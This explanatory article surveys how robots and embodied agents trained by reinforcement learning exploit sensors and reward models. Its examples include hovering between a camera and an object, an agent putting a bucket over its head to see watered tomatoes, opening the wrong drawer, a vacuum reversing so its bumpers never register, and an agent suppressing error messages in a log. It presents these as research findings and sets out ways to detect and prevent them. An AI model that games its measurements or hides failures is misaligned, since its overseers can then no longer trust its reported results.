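# Training robots and embodied agents to keep their sensors and calibration intact

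## How a robot's reward depends on its sensors

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts so that actions followed by high reward become more frequent. Engineers use it to teach robots to walk, grasp objects and assemble parts. A physical robot has to measure its success with cameras, force sensors and joint sensors on or near its moving body. The body can block those sensors, overload them, stay out of their range or knock them out of alignment. If any of these raises the reward, training makes it more common, even when the robot has failed at its task.

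The measured reward is the score the training algorithm receives, and the true outcome is what happened in the world. The measured reward should track the true outcome, and often the two agree well enough for the method to work. In *QT-Opt* (2018), seven real robot arms practised about 580,000 grasps. After 28,000 more, the system picked up objects that were not used in training on 96% of attempts.

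### One arm learning to grasp

In *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) taught a Koch arm, a low-cost robot arm, to pick up a piece of candy measuring 1 by 1 by 2 cm. The robot's policy, the learned rule that turns its sensor readings into actions, received the positions of the arm's joints and the candy's starting position. It output commands that moved the gripper and opened or closed it. The task was called "Blind Pick" because the policy received no camera images during the attempt.

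The reward subtracted points at each step in proportion to the distance between the gripper and the candy. It added a bonus for a firm grip, and a larger one for a firm grip more than 7 cm above the robot's base. Training began with about 100 demonstrations from a hand-written script that succeeded roughly a fifth of the time, and continued with 40 to 50 practice attempts on the real arm. The algorithm imitates recorded actions, giving each a weight that grows exponentially with its "advantage", the estimated amount by which it does better than the robot's usual behaviour in that situation. The best policy grasped the candy in 94% of test trials and lifted it in 89%.

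### From the fingers to the score

In a successful attempt, the jaws close on the candy and stop short of the position the policy commanded. The gripper's joint sensor reports the gap, and the software counts it as a grip. The arm then rises. A geometric model of the arm converts the angles from its joint sensors into a gripper height, and this calculated height passes 7 cm.

A depth camera records colour and distance across the workspace, and the software locates the candy by its colour. To convert the candy's position relative to the camera into a position relative to the robot, the software needs the camera's own position, which the researchers measured with a printed marker. Stored numbers like these, which convert raw readings into physical quantities, make up the calibration. The converted position is a state estimate, a best guess about the world, and the reward formula uses this estimate.

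An error can enter at any of these stages even if the candy has not moved. If the camera tilts by one degree after calibration, the estimated position of a point a metre away shifts by about 1.7 cm, which is more than the width of the candy. The grip test responds to anything that stops the jaws, so a jammed hinge would register as a held candy. Because the lifting bonus depends on the height of the gripper, a jammed gripper 7 cm up would trigger that bonus too.

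Early grasping robots judged their own success from sensor readings, which could be wrong. In *Supersizing Self-supervision* (2015), an arm raised each object by 20 cm and used the gripper's force readings to label the grasp. The robots in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (2016) recorded a success when the gripper's position reading exceeded 1 cm, which meant the fingers had not fully closed. This rule often missed thin objects, so the researchers added a drop test in which the robot photographed the bin before and after letting go of whatever it held, then compared the images. The grippers also wore unevenly over some 800,000 attempts, so the hardware producing the readings came to differ from robot to robot.

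Many current systems compute the reward with a reward model, a trained network that scores the robot's behaviour, usually from camera images. *PAKT* (2026), a method for teaching assembly tasks such as inserting a peg, uses one such network per task. The reward is 1 when the network's score for the current wrist-camera image exceeds 0.85, and 0 otherwise. In *SOLE-R1* (2026), two real Franka arms learned with a video-language model's scores of their camera images as the only reward. A reward model removes the need for a hand-written formula, but it makes errors. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) warned that a policy can reach situations unlike any in the network's training data, which the network misclassifies as successful.

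### What can go wrong in a reading

A simple sensor obeys, to a good approximation,

y = s·x + b + noise

where x is the physical quantity, y the reading, s the scale and b the offset. The calibration holds stored values of s and b, and the software recovers x by subtracting the stored offset from y and dividing by the stored scale. Whatever formula or network follows, the reward is a function of the reading, R(y). Training raises the average of R(y). The quantity x affects training only through y.

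The common troubles enter this equation at different points:

- Occlusion, the blocking of a sensor's view by the robot's body, an object or dirt, replaces x. A camera records the nearest surface along each line of sight, so with an arm in the way y becomes an accurate reading of the arm.
- Saturation cuts the equation off at the end of the sensor's range. A force sensor with a limit of 50 newtons gives the same reading for 50 and for 80. If the reward deducts points for hard contact, the last 30 newtons cost nothing.
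- Drift is slow change in the sensor or its mounting. The real s and b move while the stored ones stay as they were. Under the 1 cm gripper rule, a drift of 4 mm in the offset would let an object 7 mm thick count as a grasp. The same drift in the other direction would demand an object thicker than 14 mm.
- A blind spot is a place or a quantity for which s is close to zero, so that x can change and y hardly moves. For a single ordinary camera, distance along the line of sight is nearly such a quantity.

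The reward function R can also add a blind spot that the sensor lacks. The 2016 gripper may well have given slightly different readings for an empty grip and a sheet of card, but the 1 cm threshold treated them the same. For a camera, the equation holds only loosely, pixel by pixel, and the calibration includes the camera's position and angle.

Engineers can look for these errors by comparing a reading with the value that a model or another sensor predicts. The difference is called the residual. If the gripper's sensor detects a held object but the camera shows the candy still on the table, the residual is large, but engineers can't tell from it which reading is wrong.

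### Sensors that steer and sensors that score

The policy uses readings from control sensors to choose its actions, while readings from reward sensors are used to compute the reward. On the Koch arm, the depth camera was almost purely a reward sensor. During an attempt, its readings went to the reward and to the networks that estimate advantages, and the only information the policy had about the candy was its starting position. The joint sensors served both purposes, as did the cameras in *SOLE-R1*, which sent larger images to the reward model and smaller ones to the policy. The arms in *SOLE-R1* also had a force-torque sensor that the experiments didn't use. A sensor like that could serve as a held-out sensor, which is used only for checking and is excluded from both the policy's inputs and the reward.

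Training gives a robot opposite incentives for the two kinds of sensor. A robot with a spoiled control sensor usually performs worse. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss in simulation for seven vision-language-action models, which are policies that turn images and a written instruction into robot movements. The tests did not alter the program that judged success. On average, the policies kept 32.7% of their normal success when the camera view was partly blocked and 39.1% when noise was added to the reported position of the gripper. The size of the loss depends on the policy. In *VersaCamVLA* (2026), moving simulated cameras to positions absent from training lowered the success rate of the policy π0.5 by 16 percentage points, but lowered that of the paper's own system, designed for changing camera set-ups, by less than one.

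These policies encountered the faults only after training, so the figures measure how much a bad control sensor hurts performance, but not what a robot would learn to do about it. In one of Hu and colleagues' simulated tasks, a Koch arm had to find and lift a cube using a wrist camera with a narrow view. The reward came from the simulator's record of whether the arm had succeeded. The arm learned to sweep the camera across the workspace before reaching, and its success rate came close to 100%. Because the arm could not distort the reward, it benefited from learning to use its control sensor well.

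A robot can raise its reward by corrupting the sensor that measures it. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) simulates a fault modeled on motion-sensor failures in legged robots. When the robot moves fast enough and its total contact force passes 400 units, the reward rises by ten times the force, so hard impacts add at least 4,000. In another of the paper's tasks, an arm can raise its reward by staying in one fixed region, as if it were holding down a button. The arm seldom discovers this by moving randomly, but a standard learning algorithm found it consistently once the arm's target happened to fall inside the region.

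When the same camera supplies both the policy's observations and the reward model's input, covering the lens blocks the policy's view but may also raise its score. Whether the policy has a net incentive to cover the lens depends on the task and the reward model.

### Faults, blind spots and tampering

A misleading reading can arise in three ways. One is an accidental fault, such as a worn finger, a loose mount or a misjudgement by the software. Such faults can be frequent. In one of Hu and colleagues' real-world search tasks, where an object detector supplied the reward, 68.8% of the recorded episodes showed a high reward too early, when the target should still have been out of view. They took this as a sign of mislabelled images. Their policy still learned to search well. It trained on a fixed set of human demonstrations, so it could not collect new episodes in which the detector was wrong.

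With practice, a policy can learn to act where the sensor cannot detect what it does, even if the sensor works exactly as its maker intended. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated hand that appeared to the human judge to be grasping an object when it was only hovering between the object and the camera. The camera's view did not show the gap between the hand and the object.

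Measurement tampering is interference with a sensor or its data path. A robot arm would be tampering if it learned to push its camera askew, press a contact switch with its own elbow or overwrite a stored calibration value. Researchers who work on language models use the term slightly differently. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) apply it to cases where an AI system subverts several measurements at once to make the outcome look good. One of their hand-made examples is a short program that removes a diamond from a virtual vault and alters the function that prints the vault's contents, so that the printout still lists a diamond. They call a case like this, where every measurement is favourable but the outcome is bad, a fake positive.

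Sensor exploitation is learned behaviour that either uses a sensor's blind spot or tampers with the sensor. An accidental fault is not exploitation, but it can lead to it. For example, a gripper may bump the camera by accident. If the bump raises the reward and the policy learns to repeat it, the movement becomes tampering.

None of this requires intent, because the algorithm has no access to the true outcome and reinforces whatever scored well. Krakovna and colleagues therefore blame the task specification rather than the learning algorithm, which did what its designers built it to do. Theorists have also worked out formally when a learning system gains from tampering. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the problem as a practical one that engineers face daily. It gives the example of a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without completing its task, and advises logging real task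 metrics separately from the training reward.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a robot arm can either attempt a real grasp or hover in front of the camera lens. A real attempt succeeds 30% of the time and earns a reward of 1 when it does. Hovering never grasps anything, but it looks enough like a grasp to earn a reward of 1 on 80% of attempts. The 30% is plausible for an arm early in training, since the robots in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* succeeded on 10% to 30% of attempts when they moved at random.

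Let p be the probability that the policy hovers. The average measured reward is 0.8p + 0.3(1 − p), and the true success rate is 0.3(1 − p). At p = 0.5 these come to 0.55 and 0.15. The policy sets p through one adjustable number θ, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and training moves θ in the direction that increases the average reward. The slope of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p), so the gradient is

p(1 − p) × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

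The gradient is positive, so training moves towards hovering. One step of size 1 raises p, the probability of hovering, from 0.5 to about 0.53. The measured reward rises to 0.566 while true success falls to 0.141. On a chart of the measured reward, training appears to keep improving the robot until the reward nears 0.8, by which point the arm has almost stopped picking things up.

If real grasps succeeded 90% of the time, the gradient at p = 0.5 would be 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.9) = −0.025, and the arm would learn to hover less. But once p reaches 0.99, the arm attempts a real grasp only once in a hundred tries, so it gets little practice. Even if its success rate did reach 90%, the factor p(1 − p) would have shrunk from 0.25 to 0.0099, making the gradient towards grasping about 25 times weaker than at p = 0.5.

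## Blocked cameras and misled visual reward models

The case Krakovna and colleagues described, in which a hand hovers between an object and the camera, comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which reports joint work with DeepMind. The robot was simulated, and people judged its behaviour. An evaluator watched two short clips and picked the one closer to the goal. Software fitted a reward function to these choices, and reinforcement learning trained the policy on that function. The method needs little human time. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, made in under an hour, while the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience.

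Methods of this kind usually assume that an evaluator prefers clip A to clip B with probability

e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

where R is the reward that the software has to fit. Evaluators who can't tell a hovering hand from a grasp will choose each about half the time, and the best fit then gives both the same reward. The fitted function goes on paying for hovering in all the attempts that no person watches.

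The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. OpenAI gave no success rates from before or after the change, so the case shows that training can find a camera's blind spot but not how often this happens. Most evidence of this kind has the same weakness. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of unexpected machine behaviour because such stories mostly circulate as anecdotes.

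### The bucket and the tomatoes

In the grasping case the camera's picture stayed accurate, but *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a task in which the agent can corrupt the picture. The agent waters tomato plants on a small board by walking over them, and each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The reward at each step is the number of tomatoes that look watered. When the agent stands on a cell that holds a bucket, the bucket covers its head and every plant looks watered, though the plants have not changed.

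Standing in the bucket earns the highest possible measured reward while the tomatoes dry out. Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms on the task for a million steps each and kept a count, hidden from the agents, of the plants that were actually wet. Both algorithms learned to modify their observations, earning a high measured reward but a poor hidden score. The bucket also keeps the agent from seeing which plants need water, but an agent that already gets the maximum reward no longer needs to know. A related gridworld, Camera Dropbox, lets an agent block the camera that supervises it.

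Leike and colleagues raise an objection to their own test. An agent that knows only its observations and its reward cannot tell the bucket from an ingenious solution, such as a sprinkler that waters every plant at once. The objection is sound and also applies to physical robots. If the camera provides the only evidence of success, a covered lens and a finished task can produce the same reward.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) repeated the tomato task with language models, which received the board as text. Over 100 episodes, GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.26 and a hidden score of 3.41. GPT-4.1-mini averaged 10.72 and 3.64. Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged 5.01 on both, which implies that it stayed out of the bucket. It also kept the most tomatoes wet.

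These gaps are weak evidence of exploitation. The prompt listed the possible moves but named no goal or reward, and the models had no training on the task, so a model that stepped into the bucket wasn't responding to a score. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models by reinforcement on other gridworlds. In one, the agent loses points for stepping on a certain tile only while a supervisor is present. The models' observed and hidden rewards were close before training, but afterwards the observed reward was well above the hidden one. Nobody has yet reported the same before-and-after comparison for language models and the bucket.

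### How a reward model scores a video

Human evaluators are slow, and a robot may need thousands of attempts, so many researchers use a reward model instead. The simplest designs compare one image with a written instruction. LIV, for example, measures how similar the last frame is to the instruction. Robometer, a 2026 model, takes eight frames from an attempt and estimates the probability that the task has succeeded by the last one. RoboReward-8B grades the attempt from 1 to 5, and the software converts the grade to a number between 0 and 1.

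At each step of the video, the model in *SOLE-R1* receives the instruction, the first frame, the most recent frames and its own previous progress estimate. It writes a short explanation of what has changed, then estimates progress as a number between −100 and 100. The software limits this number to a fixed range, multiplies it by a constant and uses the result as the reward.

Training such a network requires videos with a progress label for every frame. In simulation, the researchers calculated progress from the distances between gripper, object and goal. Real videos don't include those distances, so the researchers used time instead. In a successful demonstration of T frames, frame t counts as (t − 1)/(T − 1) of the way to the goal, and segments played backwards count as lost progress. If the arm hides the object halfway through a successful demonstration, the labels still rise during those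 frames, so a network could learn to associate a hidden object with progress.

A reward model can also miss events that happen between frames, such as a latch releasing or a finger making contact, so the score may stay flat even though the robot has made progress.

### Training against reward models

*SOLE-R1* measured how much a policy's score can differ from its actual performance. For each of 40 tasks, most of them simulated, a policy started from random movements and learned only from a reward model's scores. The paper compared perceived success, the highest progress the reward model reported in an attempt, with true success, the highest ground-truth reward in an attempt, both averaged over attempts. When the reward model was GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, both general-purpose models from 2025, many policies reached high perceived success while their true success stayed near zero. With the paper's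 own reward model, policies that failed mostly scored low on both measures. Policies trained with that model succeeded at least half the time on 24 tasks, compared with seven for GPT-5 and five for Gemini 3 Pro.

The researchers, who had built one of the models being compared, then reviewed 100 attempts by hand and assigned each failure a main cause. False detection of success accounted for 42% of the failures under GPT-5, 38% under Gemini 3 Pro and 9% under the researchers' own model. This category includes mistaking a hidden object for a lifted one, and policies learned to arrange the camera or the objects to cause such mistakes in the reward model. It also includes errors made with a clear view, such as mistaking a nearby gripper for a grasp, so the percentages don't show how often a blocked view was to blame.

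When the researchers left real failed attempts out of the training data, policies exploited the resulting reward model more, by hovering near objects, lining up with them or hiding the failure from view. However, the model trained on all the data tended to give low scores when the images did not show whether the robot held the object, and some policies then received too little reward to learn anything.

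A 2025 student project at Stanford University isolated the problem of depth. A simulated arm had to bring its gripper to a red target, and the vision-language model Gemma 3 scored images from a single camera. Before any training, the students compared the scores with the true distance between gripper and target. The correlation between closeness and score was 0.6 when the gripper and target lay in a plane parallel to the image, but −0.2 when they lay along the camera's line of sight.

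The difference comes from geometry. If the target is a metre from the camera, a gripper 10 cm to one side of it appears 5.7 degrees away from it. A gripper 10 cm in front of the target appears in the same place as the target, and only 11% larger than it would at the target's distance. After training, more than 80% of the arm's final positions fell within a narrow corridor running from the camera through the target, and the arm came within the required distance on 7% of attempts. The lens was clear throughout. The policy had learned to place the gripper on the camera's line of sight to the target, the one direction in which the judge measured distance badly.

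Blocked views can also earn high scores in generated videos. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, trained networks to generate videos of robots at work, using two general-purpose video scorers as the reward. They found that blur, shadow or an obstruction hid physical errors in some of the generated videos. One of these, meant to show a two-armed robot separating two cans, scored 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality. The same scorer gave it 0.35 for agreement with the instruction, so a reward based on that second score would have been much lower.

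The videos show that a scorer can reward a hidden failure, but the scores in these runs mostly fluctuated within a narrow range, so they are poor evidence that training makes hidden failures more common. Li and colleagues later tested both scorers on 60 clips in which the task failed or the outcome was out of sight, and both gave every clip some reward. Their own system, which gives no reward when it can't verify an essential part of the task, rewarded none of the 60 clips with one underlying model and three with another. Only three of the 60 clips had an unobservable outcome, so the test provides little evidence about occlusion in particular.

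### Opening the wrong drawer

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most careful measurements of a policy trained on a misled judge. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the arm failed at its task and opened the upper drawer more than 20 mm further. The simulator recorded the drawers' positions, so the researchers knew the true outcome of every attempt without relying on a camera.

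The researchers began with a diffusion policy, a network that produces short sequences of movements by refining random noise. It succeeded on 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer on 14.1%. They trained five copies on Robometer's scores, each for 5,040 attempts, and five control copies on rewards based on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete. Robometer training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9. Control training raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by 1.6, which is within the margin of error. Training on RoboReward-8B also raised both rates.

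The effect carried over to a physical robot. The researchers ran the simulation-trained policies on a Franka Research 3 arm without further training, for 120 trials per condition:

| Policy | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on re-rendered images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

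Wrong-object failures were 14.2 points more common after Robometer training than after control training, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points. Because all the learning took place in simulation, the trials show that the learned behaviour works on hardware, but not whether an arm trained on hardware would develop it.

Nothing covered, moved or overloaded the camera in any of these experiments, and the error was in the reward function. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one. It detected that a drawer was opening but did not connect the instruction to a particular drawer. This failure is related to sensor exploitation but is not a case of it. It matters for blocked cameras because the mathematics of training is the same whether a failed attempt scores well because of a bad view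 or a bad judgement.

### Why an accurate judge can still mislead

Engineers commonly test a reward model by checking that it scores successes above failures. A standard measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success outscores a randomly chosen failure. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. On the untrained policy's attempts, Robometer reached 0.850, but only 0.539 when the failures were limited to wrong-object ones.

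The overall figure is a weighted average over the kinds of failure. Wrong-object failures made up about 17% of all failures in the drawer task, so

0.850 ≈ 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.91

The other 83% were mostly attempts that achieved little, and Robometer ranked those correctly about 91% of the time. These easy cases dominated the average, which hid how Robometer performed on the hard one. The success rate didn't reveal the problem either, because it rose along with the wrong-object failures.

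Luo and colleagues explain the joint rise with a rule about which outcomes grow. Many training methods reward the policy while penalising it for moving too far from its starting behaviour. In idealised form, they choose the policy π that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the initial policy, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from it. A large β keeps the policy close to its starting point, so 1/β measures the strength of optimisation. Let r(τ) be the reward for an attempt τ. Setting the derivative with respect to π(τ) to zero, under the condition that the probabilities sum to 1, gives

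π(τ) = π₀(τ) · e^(r(τ)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Training multiplies the probability of each attempt by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Now group the attempts into outcomes, such as success or a wrong drawer. Write k for 1/β, p₀(c) for the initial share of outcome c, and p(c) for its share after training. Adding up the attempts in each group gives

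p(c) = p₀(c) × (average of e^(kr) within c) / (average of e^(kr) over all attempts)

Both averages start from the initial policy's attempts. Taking the logarithm and differentiating with respect to k, at k = 0, leaves

growth rate of log p(c) = (average reward of c) − (average reward of all attempts)

Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is higher than the average over all attempts. A failure can therefore become more common even if it scores below success, as long as most of the alternatives score lower. In the drawer task, wrong-object failures averaged 0.61 and successes 0.64, while the average over all attempts was 0.32, so the rule predicts that both will become more common.

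Sometimes only some of the attempts compete with each other. In a second task, the arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube stood nearby. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so each decoy stack replaced a target stack. The relevant comparison was therefore between those two outcomes. Before training, the researchers predicted that only one of three arrangements would go wrong, the one where decoy stacks scored 0.67 on average and target stacks 0.55. Training raised decoy stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement. In the other two, it eliminated them, and success reached 88% and 84%.

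### The rule applied to a blocked camera

*CRITICHACK* did not test occlusion, but its rule needs only shares and scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an arm's initial attempts fall into three groups. Successes make up 20% and score 0.8. Attempts in which the arm fails but blocks the camera's view make up 5% and score 0.7. The remaining 75% fail in full view and score 0.2. The average score is

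0.20 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.345

Successes and blocked views are both above this average, so both should grow. At k = 2, each share is multiplied by e^(2r) and divided by the total:

| Outcome | Initial share | Score | Share × e^(2r) | Share at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20% | 0.8 | 0.991 | 43% |
| Blocked view | 5% | 0.7 | 0.203 | 9% |
| Visible failure | 75% | 0.2 | 1.119 | 48% |

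The success rate has more than doubled, but blocked views have nearly doubled too. An engineer who tracked only the success rate would see only the improvement. The reward model in this example also has a perfect AUROC, because every success outscores every failure.

As optimisation gets stronger, the average score rises, and the share of blocked views grows until that average reaches 0.7, the score a blocked view receives. At that point, k ≈ 4.9, blocked views make up 11% of attempts and successes 74%. The share of blocked views then slowly declines. If blocked views scored 0.9 instead, their share would continue to grow at the expense of real successes and overtake them at k ≈ 13.9. Luo and colleagues saw this second pattern in some runs of a restricted version of the drawer task, where wrong-object failures came to dominate and success fell.

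The rule also gives engineers a test to run before training. They record attempts by the initial policy, label the outcomes, score each attempt with the reward model and compare the average scores for each outcome. In CriticHack this took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The rule's prediction was correct in all nine main studies, and in seven of them it was made in advance. On a physical robot, a person would have to label the videos, and to label cases of occlusion they would need a view that the arm hadn't blocked.

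The formula is also limited because an outcome with an initial share of zero stays at zero, whatever its score. If the initial policy never covers the camera, the test has no covered views to examine, but a real training run may produce behaviour that the initial policy never showed. Luo and colleagues therefore treat the rule as a first approximation when training adjusts the whole network.

### Putting the other objects back

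Once the test flags a reward model, slower training only delays the damage. Luo and colleagues changed the images instead. After each simulated attempt, they copied the final state of the scene, moved every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position, re-rendered the images and gave them to the same Robometer. If the arm had pulled the upper drawer further open, the new images showed it only partly open, as it was at the start, and the attempt lost most of its score. The average score for wrong-object failures dropped from 0.61 to 0.19, below the average for all attempts.

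Training on this re-rendered reward raised success in the simulated drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, about the same as training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. Re-rendering the pictures without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. A cruder rule, which cancelled the reward whenever an unnamed object moved, failed on the drawers because successful attempts often nudged neighbouring drawers.

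The method needs no outcome labels, but it needs a simulator that can rearrange the scene. It would also do little about an arm in front of the lens. The reset moves the unnamed objects but not the robot, so the arm would block the new picture too.

### Evaluators who see part of the scene

The 0.7 for blocked views in the invented example stands for a guess about what lies behind the arm. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) offers a theory of such guesses for human evaluators. Let s be everything that happened in an attempt and O(s) the part that the evaluator saw. The evaluator holds a belief B, which assigns a probability to each course of events that could have produced that view. If G(s) is the true value of the attempt, the evaluator's score is the average value over those possibilities:

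G_obs(s) = sum over s′ of B(s′ given O(s)) × G(s′)

Two different attempts that look the same receive the same score. In one of the paper's examples, a software agent installs programs while a person reads the log. The agent can use a command that discards error messages, so an empty log may mean either that the installation worked or that the agent hid an error. The score then depends on how likely the person thinks a hidden error is.

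Suppose the robot's arm blocks the camera during a grasp, and let q be the probability the evaluator assigns to the grasp having succeeded. A blocked attempt earns an average reward of q, while a visible attempt earns the robot's real success rate, so blocking the camera increases reward whenever q is higher than that rate. An evaluator who knew that blocked views nearly always concealed failures would set q close to zero, which would remove the advantage. But a high q may be accurate early in training, when the arm blocks the camera by accident, sometimes during good grasps. Training then changes how often blocked views conceal successful grasps, so the same q can become inaccurate.

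The theory splits the evaluator's mistakes into two quantities. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the evaluator overrates attempts, and E⁻ the average amount by which the evaluator underrates them. Then

average score = average true value + E⁺ − E⁻

Suppose a policy has the best possible average score but a lower true value than some honest alternative. Since its score is at least as high as the alternative's, its E⁺ must be larger than the alternative's, its E⁻ must be smaller, or both. The paper calls raising the score through a larger E⁺ "deceptive inflation" and lowering E⁻ at the expense of the true value "overjustification".

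An example with invented numbers illustrates both. One arm grasps in full view and succeeds 60% of the time, so its score is 0.6. Another arm always blocks the camera and succeeds 10% of the time, and the evaluator's q is 0.7. The evaluator overrates each failure by 0.7, and 90% of attempts fail, so E⁺ is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. It underrates each success by 0.3, and 10% of attempts succeed, so E⁻ is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. The blocking arm's score is 0.10 + 0.63 − 0.03 = 0.70, which is higher than the other arm's 0.6.

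Overjustification is the opposite problem, in which a robot can perform worse because it works to be seen, even though its measurements become more accurate. Suppose an arm succeeds 60% of the time with its gripper in the way, but a sceptical evaluator with q = 0.4 scores it at only 0.4. If the arm holds every object up to the lens, it drops some of them and succeeds only 50% of the time, but its score rises to 0.5.

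A visual reward model's score depends only on the images it receives, so two attempts that produce identical images get identical scores, however large the network is.

### Depth cues, second viewpoints and wrist cameras

Depth cues such as OpenAI's white lines help a judge distinguish a hand in front of an object from a hand around it, as long as the picture contains the information needed to tell them apart. They don't show surfaces that the hand conceals, and an arm can cover the lines too. A depth camera also measures only the distance to the nearest surface, so it would reveal that the hand was too close to the lens but could not show whether the fingers behind it held anything.

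A second viewpoint helps because two positions that coincide in one image usually appear apart in another taken from the side. In the Stanford project, the students gave half of the simulated training copies a front view and the other half a side view. The arm's success rate rose from 7% to 41%, and the corridor along the line of sight disappeared. Success required ending within 0.05 units of the target, and 95% of attempts ended within 0.12. Most attempts still missed, and the task involved no objects that could hide the target from both views. When a gripper closes around a small part, both cameras may see only the backs of its fingers.

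How the software combines the views also matters. In the invented occlusion case, suppose a second camera has a clear view of the failure, so the blocked attempts score 0.2 from that view and still score 0.7 from the first. If the reward is the average of the two scores, those attempts receive 0.45, which is above the new overall average of about 0.33. Their share therefore still grows, though only from 5% to 5.5% at k = 2. If the reward is the lower of the two scores, they receive 0.2 and their share shrinks to 3.4%.

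Taking the lower score can deny the robot reward for a successful grasp, because a real grasp often hides the object from at least one camera. The cautious judge in *SOLE-R1* caused the same problem by giving low scores to attempts that only one view showed clearly. An automatic alarm for blocked lenses could identify which view to ignore, but if ignoring a view raises the score, training would reward the policy for triggering the alarm.

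A wrist camera sits close to the fingers, so it is well placed to show whether an object is between the jaws, and it can see past an arm that blocks a fixed camera. But it moves with the robot, so the policy controls what it shows. A policy can bring the gripper so near an object that the object fills the frame, or turn the camera away from a part that has fallen. In *SOLE-R1*, the gripper also blocked the wrist view during brief contacts, which the reward model then missed. The policy can't move a fixed camera mounted outside the arm's reach, although the arm can still block its view of the object.

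## Blind spots, overload and wear in contact, force and motion sensors

A camera rarely shows how hard a gripper is pressing, so engineers add sensors that respond to touch, force and movement. Their readings are simpler than images, often a single number or a yes-or-no signal, but these sensors also have blind spots and operating limits.

### Bump switches and the vacuum that drove backwards

A bump switch is a pair of electrical contacts behind a movable plate. A collision pushes the plate, the contacts close, and the software receives a 1 instead of a 0. The switch gives the same reading for a tap and a crash, and it doesn't detect collisions elsewhere on the body.

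The best-known story about such a blind spot comes from a tweet posted on 8 November 2018 under the name Custard Smingleigh. Smingleigh described connecting a neural network to a Roomba, a robot vacuum, with a reward that encouraged speed and discouraged hitting the bumper sensors. The robot "learnt to drive backwards, because there are no bumpers on the back."

*Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of a public list of such cases, quotes the tweet and credits a Tumblr post for pointing to it. The entry has no video and cites no paper. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that introduced the list, describes it as a compilation of earlier collections and invites readers to submit more, so being listed does not confirm that an event happened. The vacuum was supposedly a physical robot, but the only evidence is its owner's word, so the case is best treated as an anecdote.

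The story fits the hardware. In *Don't Fear the Robot*, Jones (2020), who co-invented the Roomba, explains that one routine in the original model constantly drove the robot forward. When a switch on the front bumper closed, a second routine took over and spun the robot away from the side it had hit. Because its body was round, it could always turn in place to get free. A robot that only drives forward and turns has little use for a rear bumper, so the blind spot did no harm until a learned policy could choose to reverse. Many later models also have infrared sensors that slow the robot before a collision. *Light bumpers are funny*, an owner's web page about a 600-series Roomba, places that model's six sensors between about 40 degrees left of straight ahead and 64 degrees right.

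Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot earns 1 point per metre and loses 5 for each bump the switches register. Driving forward at full speed for a minute, it covers 20 metres and hits three things, so it scores 5. Driving forward carefully, it covers 12 metres and hits nothing, so it scores 12. Reversing at full speed, it covers 20 metres and hits three things, but the switches register none of the bumps, so it scores 20. Doubling the penalty lowers the first score to −10 and leaves the other two unchanged. Reversing therefore scores higher than careful driving however large the penalty on registered bumps is.

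In Smingleigh's account, the bumper still worked but the robot avoided using it, so this would be sensor exploitation through a blind spot, without tampering.

A better-documented physical robot also learned to go backwards, in this case because its reward took no account of the direction of travel. Vamplew (2004), in *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning*, ran a learning algorithm on board a small Lego robot. According to the public list, which credits Vamplew for the example, the robot could turn left, turn right or move forward, and earned reward for staying on a track. Instead of following the track around a curve, it learned to alternate left and right turns, which carried it backwards along a straight section. A better track sensor would not have helped, because the robot really was on the track.

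### Walking without touching the ground

A walking robot can detect its steps with a switch or pressure pad in each foot. In simulation, the physics program supplies the same information directly. Researchers often summarise a gait by the share of time each foot spends on the ground:

m = (1/T) × (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T)

T is the number of time steps in the attempt, and δ is 1 at each time step when the foot touches the ground and 0 otherwise. A foot that touches the ground for 60 of 200 time steps has a share of 0.3. The measure distinguishes a hop from a shuffle, but it leaves out knees, elbows and hips.

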